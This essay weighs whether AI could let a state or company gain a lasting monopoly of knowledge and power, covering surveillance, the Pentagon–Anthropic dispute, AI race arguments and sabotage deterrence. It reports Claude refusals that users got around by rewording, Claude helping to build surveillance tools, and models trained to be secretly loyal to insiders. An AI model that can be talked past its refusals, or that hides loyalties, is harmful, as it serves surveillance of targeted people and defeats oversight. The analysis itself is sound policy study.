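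In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that because of AI, the wish to concentrate information, once the main handicap of dictatorships, "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century". He accepted that central planning failed in the twentieth century because nobody could process so much information in one place. But he argued that AI can process it, and usually improves with more data. A government that put the records of a billion people into one database would therefore train better algorithms than one that respected privacy and had partial records on a million.

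The two arguments are partly about different kinds of knowledge. A government can seize medical records that already exist, but much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind exists only because somebody has a reason to find it out. The agent looks for half-empty ships because he earns his living by filling them, and the foreman may lie about his machines if the truth would raise his quota. Computers have helped the centre. Sensors now record much of what foremen used to keep in their heads, and a large retailer can manage the stock of thousands of shops from one office, though it still relies on market prices to judge what the goods are worth.

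A ruler also needs to know much less than a planner does. To stay in power, he has to know who might remove him, but not which ships are sailing half-empty. The Soviet Union planned its economy badly for decades while its secret police kept organised opposition small. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to expect an all-controlling state to be poor, but a weaker reason to expect it to fall.

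### The argument by premise

Anyone who thinks that a monopoly of knowledge would lead to lasting totalitarian rule has to defend five premises:

1. Surveillance becomes cheap enough to cover everyone.
2. The ruler can find opposition before it organises.
3. Ruling takes fewer willing helpers, because machines do the work of analysts, police and soldiers.
4. No outside rival remains that could defeat the regime or show its subjects a better life.
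5. The ruler's death no longer brings change.

A dictator in a single country could benefit from cheap surveillance, early detection and obedient machines without a monopoly of knowledge. His regime would become worldwide and permanent only if it also had no rivals and outlived him. Small disagreements about the five premises make a large difference to the conclusion. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, there is a 33 percent chance that all five are true. If each has a 50 percent chance, the combined chance is 3 percent.

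### What surveillance used to cost

In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by the usual estimate, 189,000 informers. In a country of 16.4 million, that was one Stasi employee or informer for every 59 inhabitants. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk puts the number of informers nearer 109,000, which would make the ratio one for every 82. At the first ratio, China would need about 24 million people to do the same work today.

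Much of that labour went into listening to calls, reading letters and writing reports, which AI can now do for very little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several governments that appear to be making this saving. Anthropic found and banned the users between January and July 2026. In Mali, a consultant who was probably working alone used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The system can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number.

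Anthropic also describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts, and now a single office with an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members, and its report template had a section for anything officials could use to pressure the person being investigated.

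The Stasi's informers joined opposition groups and learned who trusted whom. AI can also help recruit informers. An operator who worked in Chinese and spoke no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect, offering them money to report on Uyghur fighters in the Syrian army.

All this comes from Anthropic's own account, which covers only the users it caught. Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security. One case has outside support. What Anthropic saw of a commercial surveillance firm closely matches a brochure that the journalists' network Forbidden Stories described in 2023. Some of the operations were also small. An Iranian organisation that used Claude claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year, about one Iranian in 14,000.

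Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that AI is making surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). None of the surveillance cases involved the company's most powerful models. When Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, the intelligence service ran the finished system on its own computers with a different model. The evidence that surveillance has become cheap is good, but the saving is available to many governments at once, which makes a monopoly of knowledge less likely and local repression easier.

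### What frightened people hide

The Stasi knew its organised opponents well. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. Five months later the Berlin Wall opened, because hundreds of thousands of people who belonged to no such group had joined the protests.

The economist Timur Kuran explained this kind of surprise in *Now Out of Never* (1991). People who fear punishment pretend to support the regime, which he calls *preference falsification*, and each will protest only once enough others do. In his example, a society has ten people, who will join a protest when 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent of the population, respectively, are already protesting. The first person protests alone, and nobody follows because only 10 percent are protesting. If the second person becomes slightly angrier and is willing to join at 10 percent, the total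 rises to 20 percent, which brings in the third person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. An observer could not have told the two cases apart before the protest began.

A secret police force that knew everyone's threshold could arrest the second person in time. But the fear that keeps people quiet also hides their thresholds. Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, called this the *dictator's dilemma* in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more a ruler can punish people, the less they tell him what they think, so he can't distinguish the loyal from the frightened and has to spend heavily to buy support.

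Officials mislead their rulers too. During China's Great Leap Forward, they claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, almost twice the real one. The state took grain from the villages on the basis of such claims, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

AI trained on what people write in a dictatorship is also affected by what they leave out. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts (2021) trained the same kind of language software on two Chinese online encyclopedias, Baidu Baike, which is censored, and the Chinese Wikipedia. The Baidu version associated democracy with more negative words and the Communist Party with more positive ones, and these differences affected how programs built on the software classified news headlines.

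Yang's later paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, found that AI is worse at identifying content to censor when its training data was produced under greater repression. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped. This counts against the argument that a monopolist could rule the world, because worldwide censorship would remove the uncensored writing that the censor's tools need to work.

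*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that a ruler's AI may also feed his errors back to him. In a democracy, they wrote, elections and a free press sometimes correct AI's mistakes, whereas a dictator may take the output as independent confirmation of what he already believes.

Suppose a ruler has 20 officers looking for dissidents in two equally disloyal towns, and each officer finds about ten a year. He first sends ten officers to each town, and by chance they find 120 dissidents in one and 80 in the other. Software trained on these figures then sends 12 officers to the first town and 8 to the second. They again find about 120 and 80, which seems to confirm that the first town is more disloyal, although the only difference is the number of officers.

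A ruler can check his officials' reports against data they don't control. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about a third. A dictator can buy the same images. He can also let people complain. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together in the street, whether or not they were critical. This gives the government some idea of what people think while making it harder for them to act together.

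Harari replies that machines could judge people's opinions without relying on what they say. He imagined North Koreans wearing bracelets that record their blood pressure and brain activity as they listen to a speech by their leader. But a racing pulse may mean anger, fear or enthusiasm, and frightened people have reason to be nervous whatever they believe. To tell these apart, the software would need examples from people whose real opinions somebody already knew.

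The replies are stronger against the problem of lying officials than against the problem of silent subjects. A government can count lights and trucks without asking anyone. A person's threshold for joining a protest is harder to learn, because it depends partly on what other people will do, and the person may not know it either. Rulers don't need to know it if they can reliably stop crowds from forming. Facial recognition seems to have reduced protest in China, but not enough to reliably prevent crowds.

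### Who carries out the orders

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The authorities expected the march, because it took place every Monday, and had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. Nobody gave the order to fire. The leaders in Berlin hesitated, the local commanders pulled back and the Soviet troops in the country stayed in their barracks.

China's leaders had faced a similar decision four months earlier. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and later went to prison for it. Other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. In both countries, the outcome depended on whether leaders would order a massacre and whether enough armed men would carry it out, not on how much the government knew.

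AI could therefore strengthen a ruler more by replacing those men than by informing him. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this safeguard. Machines are far from replacing a whole army, which needs people to repair vehicles, guard prisoners and search houses. But the analysts whom the Chinese religious affairs unit no longer needs might have warned a target or leaked a file.

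Developers can train a model to refuse some orders, but Claude's refusals in Anthropic's report were inconsistent. Claude turned down requests for help with covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. It also refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user reworded the request and got advice that named ten private citizens for coercive questioning, close monitoring or other measures. When Iranian units openly asked Claude to profile people, it refused, but it helped them write much of the software they used to do it.

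A general who refuses an order may inspire other officers to refuse, and his superiors have to find a replacement. When an AI model refuses, the user can try another prompt, and a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can train it to stop refusing. Klein told Axios that some users moved to open models when Anthropic's restrictions became too troublesome.

### Rivals and successors

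War, resistance and failed successions have brought down most totalitarian states, according to an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours on whether such a regime could last for centuries. Rival states can threaten a regime even without a war. East Germans watched West German television, and when Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands of them left. A poor regime with no richer neighbour would have less to fear from its own failures, which also makes Hayek's argument less reassuring.

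In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowered the estimate to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if it falls to one. He made clear that these numbers are guesses, but the last is 250 times the one before it, so in his view the risk depends almost entirely on whether independent countries survive. An information monopoly would not eliminate them by itself. The American monopoly of the atomic bomb did not, and a state that knew all its rivals' secrets would still have to disarm them.

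A world without rivals could also be fairly free. Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and counts a democratic world republic as one possible example. A singleton's actions would depend on who controlled it and on whether anyone inside it could still oppose its decisions.

A ruler's death has sometimes loosened totalitarian rule. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and before the end of the month his successors had ordered the release of about 1.2 million prisoners. In China, Mao's successors arrested his closest allies within weeks of his death in 1976 and soon began to dismantle his economic system. But the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice without AI.

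*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that general AI could allow a regime to avoid changing after its ruler dies. A ruler could write down his goals in great detail and leave AI systems to interpret and enforce them. If some systems began to drift, others could compare them with stored copies and restore them. The paper argues that an institution with general AI and no serious military or economic rivals could pursue the same goals in this way for at least millions of years. This is a claim about what is technically possible, not a prediction that anyone will do it.

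The part about storage is hard to dispute. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others, and a computer repairs damaged copies every year to match the majority. With three copies, the repair fails if at least two are damaged in the same year, which has a chance of about 0.03 percent. With 11 copies, at least six would have to be damaged in the same year, which would happen about once in two billion years.

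Copying a file also preserves any mistakes in it. The ruler must first build an AI that wants what he wants, and be confident that it will keep interpreting his goals as he would, even in situations he never imagined. Every dictator who delegates has a version of this problem. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari is less sure that AI favours tyrants than he was in 2018. He recalls the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. Sejanus became the most powerful man in Rome until Tiberius found out and had him killed. An AI that filtered all of a dictator's information and commanded his weapons would be in a stronger position than Sejanus was. A dictator who understood this might refuse to hand over so much control, but the succession would then still be left to human beings.

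80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 percent. It gives a ruler who has the necessary technology and tries to entrench himself a 5 percent chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Caplan's estimate of 5 percent over ten centuries is similar, at about half a percent per century if the risk is spread evenly, although he defines the outcome differently. Neither estimate is based on anything like a record of past cases. Both also exclude short-lived regimes such as the Khmer Rouge, which killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years.

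### Oversight in democracies

A democratic government that learned almost everything about its citizens would still face courts, elections and a free press. But its intelligence services work in secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether they obey the law, and the law makes exceptions for them.

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, argues that AI may change surveillance as much as the growth of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s. The group thinks British agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict people's movements. It had to infer this from leaks, procurement notices, official statements and other countries' practices, so its claims about how the agencies use AI are less well supported than its claims about the law. It found that the agencies can claim exemptions from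 safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main law on British surveillance, has serious gaps in how it covers AI.

That Act does impose limits, such as requiring both a minister and a senior judge to approve the most intrusive warrants. But a 2024 amendment created lighter rules for large datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, such as some public records. An official review had found that the existing rules made it harder for the agencies to train machine-learning systems. Even these datasets can reveal a great deal once software combines them.

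Oversight can also be slow. In 2023 a British tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had held people's data unlawfully between 2014 and 2019. In the United States, the independent board that had examined the NSA's phone records programme lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members.

In the United States, police have generally needed a warrant since 2018 to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar records from data brokers without one. This gap matters more as AI improves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI could assemble such records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" automatically and on a massive scale.

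### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Amodei was explaining why his company, Anthropic, had refused a demand from the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

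NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having the final say. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

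In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) objects that armed forces can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. Voters can also remove a government but not a company's board. Amodei answered that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

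Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the two courts ruled in opposite ways.

On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The judge noted that just before the designation Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security, and that officials kept negotiating with it afterwards. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. The court issued a permanent injunction against that designation.

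On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its supply chain under a second law, FASCSA. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system, whereas FASCSA covers the risk from "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require the government to show bad intent. It was enough that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, like the law in the California case, required malicious intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also found that the Pentagon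 had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it. Until the full court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

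None of this is evidence that the Pentagon has used Claude for mass surveillance, but Anthropic could not easily have found out if it had. Anthropic's ban was only a contract term that it had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. For the same reason, its September report describes what Malian and Chinese officials did with Claude but contains little about what American agencies do with it on classified networks.

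The dispute shows how a democracy differs from the regimes in that report. A company refused its government in public, sued it and won in one court. But Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. As long as several companies sell comparable models, a government can choose one that accepts its terms. A company with no competitors could refuse far more effectively, but everyone would then depend on its judgement.

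### Could a company hold such power?

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff argues that some companies already hold a new kind of power through what they know. They record far more about their users than they need to provide a service, use the surplus to predict behaviour and sell the predictions. A prediction is most reliable when the company helps to bring it about, so the company has a reason to influence what people do. One of her examples is the game Pokémon Go, whose makers charged businesses for the players it brought to them.

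Zuboff calls the power of these companies *instrumentarian* and distinguishes it from totalitarian rule. A totalitarian state wants its subjects to believe in it and terrorises those who don't, whereas these companies don't care what people believe as long as people's behaviour is profitable. In a 2021 *New York Times* essay, she described the result as an "epistemic coup", in which private companies decide who gets to know what. That comes close to an information monopoly, although several competing companies share that control.

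Evgeny Morozov, in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), objected that Shoshana Zuboff treats surveillance capitalism as a new economic system when it is mostly ordinary competition for profit and market share. Cory Doctorow, in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), argued that she believed the companies' sales talk about how well they can influence people. In his view, their real power comes from monopoly, which leaves users without alternatives and which governments know how to break up.

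The measured effects are mostly small. On the day of the 2010 American congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 extra votes, including votes by the users' friends. That is less than 1 percent of the number of people who saw the message, which is far from controlling behaviour, but it is more than the margin in many close elections. A company that showed such a message only to one party's supporters could change a result without anyone noticing. The experiment also predates chatbots that can argue with each person individually.

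A company would still need force to rule. The British East India Company governed much of India with its own army, which had nearly 200,000 men by 1803, until the British government took over in 1858. No technology company has a comparable army, and states can stop even very rich companies. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Jack Ma's financial company, Ant Group, two days before it was due to take place. It would have been the largest in history. In June 2026, the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours.

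A company might get round this if governments ran their armies and police on its models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a few people at a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and that the loyalty might then spread to every system built on it. The Pentagon at first claimed that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it, but later dropped the claim, and the California court found it undisputed that the company has no such access. Cutting off a developer's access after delivery would not remove a loyalty trained into the model, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect one by inspecting a finished model.

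## Racing to deny a rival the monopoly, and the alternatives

The fear that one actor could come to know and control nearly everything leads some people to urge democracies to build powerful AI faster, and others to urge every country to slow down. Both sides usually write about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Superintelligence would provide more than near-perfect information about rivals, but it raises the same dilemma of whether to take the lead first or try to stop anyone from taking it.

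### The case for going faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In outline, it has four premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, probably soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else.
3. Domination by a democracy would be less dangerous than domination by an autocracy.
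4. China is trying to get there first, or soon will be.

If all four are true, the United States and its allies should go as fast as they can. Aschenbrenner thought speed could even help with safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to take precautions. A country two years ahead can stop for six months and still come first, which isn't possible with a two-week lead. The United States could then use its lead to negotiate international safety rules.

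Amodei similarly argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. At best, he thought, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position after the Soviet collapse. That same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a project to acquire general AI, modeled on the Manhattan Project.

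*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out further arguments for it. One is that if AI will cure diseases and make people richer, delaying it would mean more deaths and less wealth. Another is that slowing AI down could also slow safety research, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones and may soon use the advanced ones as assistants.

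Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, gives a different reason for moving quickly in a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before general AI arrives, when governments can't tell how far along their rivals are and so assume the worst. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster progress would shorten this period, provided governments could see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power each was using.

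Kreps also expects general AI to make crises safer by forecasting how a blockade or a set of sanctions would play out. If both sides' systems gave similar forecasts, each side would be less likely to misread the other. A shared forecast could have helped the two overconfident states in the earlier example that fought over a province. But each side would have to trust the forecast, and each would have a reason to supply false data.

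Her argument supports fast progress that everyone can see, which is hard to combine with a race for a monopoly. She accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She expected general AI to take another 15 to 30 years. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies that fear losing cut corners on safety and security.

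### The case against

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

The race could start a war. A nuclear power that expects another country's superintelligence project to leave it defenceless may attack the project first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk. The rival might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then it would not be racing. The leader might hide its project, but it would need enormous data centres and power supplies that satellites can see. Or the rival might hold back because it thinks it can still win, but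 then the race must be close, and the leader is not far enough ahead to slow down for safety.

That last point is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, because China has more reason to attack as America's lead grows. Espionage makes the problem worse. If a rival's spies succeed, the rival keeps pace and nobody gets a monopoly, but if they fail, it has a stronger motive to use force.

The developers could also lose control of what they build. A lead becomes decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to respond, and that pace would leave the developers very little time to test each new system. If an AI that could defeat any army stopped obeying, it could also defeat its owner's army.

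Finally, the winner might not remain a democracy. The few people in charge of a system able to overpower China could also use it against opponents at home. A fast and secret project would give courts, legislators and voters little chance to limit it beforehand. Aschenbrenner's third premise compares the governments that might win but does not account for how winning could change them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add slower dangers, such as a series of disruptions that eventually leaves society unable to recover, or people handing more and more decisions to machines until they can no longer reverse the process. They list five kinds of catastrophe and point out that someone who rejects one still has to consider the others. If the five were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent.

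They also doubt that the first country to build general AI could dominate the rest. If it couldn't, winning the race would be worth less, and losing would be less frightening because the losers could catch up. These doubts therefore weaken the case for racing, but they don't add to the case that a race would be catastrophic.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question what the United States would do with a lead. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would want strict safety rules, but they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They add that the United States isn't consistently racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. (These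 papers are not independent of one another. Dung also contributed to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.)

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can agree that superintelligence is possible and would give its owner enormous power. They disagree about whether a country that races alone and wins would be better off than if nobody had raced.

Game theorists distinguish two situations that depend on the answer. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each country would rather race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In a *trust dilemma*, each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the first to represent the view of those who favour racing, and Katzke and Futerman argue for the second. The table shows what one country gets in each case, using their illustrative numbers. (Katzke and Futerman's own table swaps the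 2 and the 0, but their text describes the game shown here.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, the country would need to be more than 50 percent sure. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so the country should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

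Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a self-interested country would race. The United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. But if racing also carries a 15 percent chance of war, and the United States considers war equally bad, the total risk from building rises to 23.5 percent and holding back becomes safer. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent would also make holding back safer, even with no risk of war.

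Nobody knows the real figures, and leaders may not object to every danger. A president or party chief who expected to control the system personally might welcome the concentration of power at home. Some might also accept a very high risk to avoid defeat. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 percent.

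Katzke and Futerman make a good case that the dangers of racing are large enough to create a trust dilemma, at least for a government that cares about its country's survival and its constitution. But two countries in a trust dilemma may still race if neither believes the other will hold back. To avoid that, each needs a way to find out what the other is doing, or to stop it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

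Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any such project before it succeeds. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. They reject a national project to win a monopoly, partly because satellites could easily find it and many of its researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because neither side could check that the other was obeying it.

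A state would carry out the threat in stages, beginning by spying on the project. It could then bribe an employee to corrupt the training data, or hack the computers so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. Hendrycks and his colleagues believe that AI powers already face this threat, since sabotage is easier than defence. Putting a large data centre deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

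Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. Sabotage has to happen before the dangerous event, so each side must know a great deal about a project that its rival wants to hide.

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project must first find the project and distinguish it from ordinary AI. Satellite pictures alone can't show whether a data centre is training a customer-service assistant or a system meant to design its own successor. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest hacking employees' phones or the company's Slack messages, and using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

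A government must also find out in time to act. They describe a project in which thousands of AI researchers work around the clock and compress a decade of progress into a year. If a spy's report on that project took a month to reach a decision-maker, it would miss ten months of progress at the normal pace. A government that acts before it is certain, to avoid acting too late, may attack a harmless data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

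The attacker must then judge whether its sabotage worked. Training a large model is unpredictable, so the victim may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault. But the attacker may not know how much damage it did, or whether the victim has a second project elsewhere. Even successful sabotage may cause only a delay, as Stuxnet did.

Finally, the state being deterred must know that its rivals can carry out the threat. But if a rival proves that it has broken into a computer network, the owner will fix the weakness, just as a state replaces a code it knows has been broken. The threats that still work after a state reveals them, such as missile strikes on data centres, are also the most dangerous to carry out.

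The value of dominance makes deterrence harder still. Suppose a government values dominance at ten times the cost of the project. If it risks only the money it spends, sabotage will deter it only if it thinks the project has more than a 90 percent chance of failing. The attacker could threaten further punishment, but that brings back the risk of a wider war.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They add that leaders might take the risk if they could see that the other side's AI was improving explosively, just as President Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. A state's threat of war might therefore be most credible when it was almost too late for an attack to help.

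In the collection from RAND and Perry World House, Karl Mueller considers how states could avert attacks on their AI projects by protecting or hiding their data centres, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring their rivals. He warns that a state that can't identify its attacker will struggle to retaliate. States that protect or hide their projects well also weaken the threat of sabotage, so Hendrycks and his colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

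Sabotage could plausibly slow a rival down, but there is little reason to think that threatening it would keep the peace for long. Relying on this threat would also intensify the race for information, because each state would need excellent spies inside its rivals' laboratories. Deterrence would break down if one state gained an information monopoly, since that state could watch everyone else's projects and hide its own. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary and hope it will lead states to accept inspections.

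### Inspecting without revealing too much

An inspector has to learn enough to detect cheating without learning how to defeat the country being inspected. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because this is so hard.

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Soviet leaders refused and called it spying. They had a good military reason to refuse, because the photographs would have shown how weak Soviet forces were and where to bomb them. The proposal would have exposed much less about the United States, since foreigners could already learn a great deal about it from maps and newspapers.

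A 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles came closer to a fair exchange. American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived next to an American one in Utah. The Americans could X-ray large missile containers leaving Votkinsk to check for banned missiles, but they could not enter the factory to study how the Soviets built permitted ones.

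Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would fail, because armies and businesses use the same systems for too many purposes. They are more hopeful about a ban limited to superintelligence. Building it would currently require the largest data centres, and no country's economy depends on it yet. But the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell ordinary assistants and train them on the same kinds of chips. An inspector would have to know what a data centre was training, which the company would want to keep secret. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better methods will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make such projects much harder to find.

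Technical tools could reduce the problem. A chip could show roughly where it was by answering signals from known locations. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Tamper-evident cameras could confirm that the chips had stayed in place. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that an AI could inspect the code at a data centre and report only whether the project broke the rules. The two governments would still have to agree on who built the inspector, because the builder could secretly rig it, as Crypto AG did with the encryption machines it sold.

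Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a less ambitious proposal in the RAND and Perry World House collection. Leading states and companies could form a cartel that required military AI to look different from civilian AI, for instance by running on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. This could make military systems easier to recognise, but it would not help much against a company that openly sought superintelligence as a commercial product.

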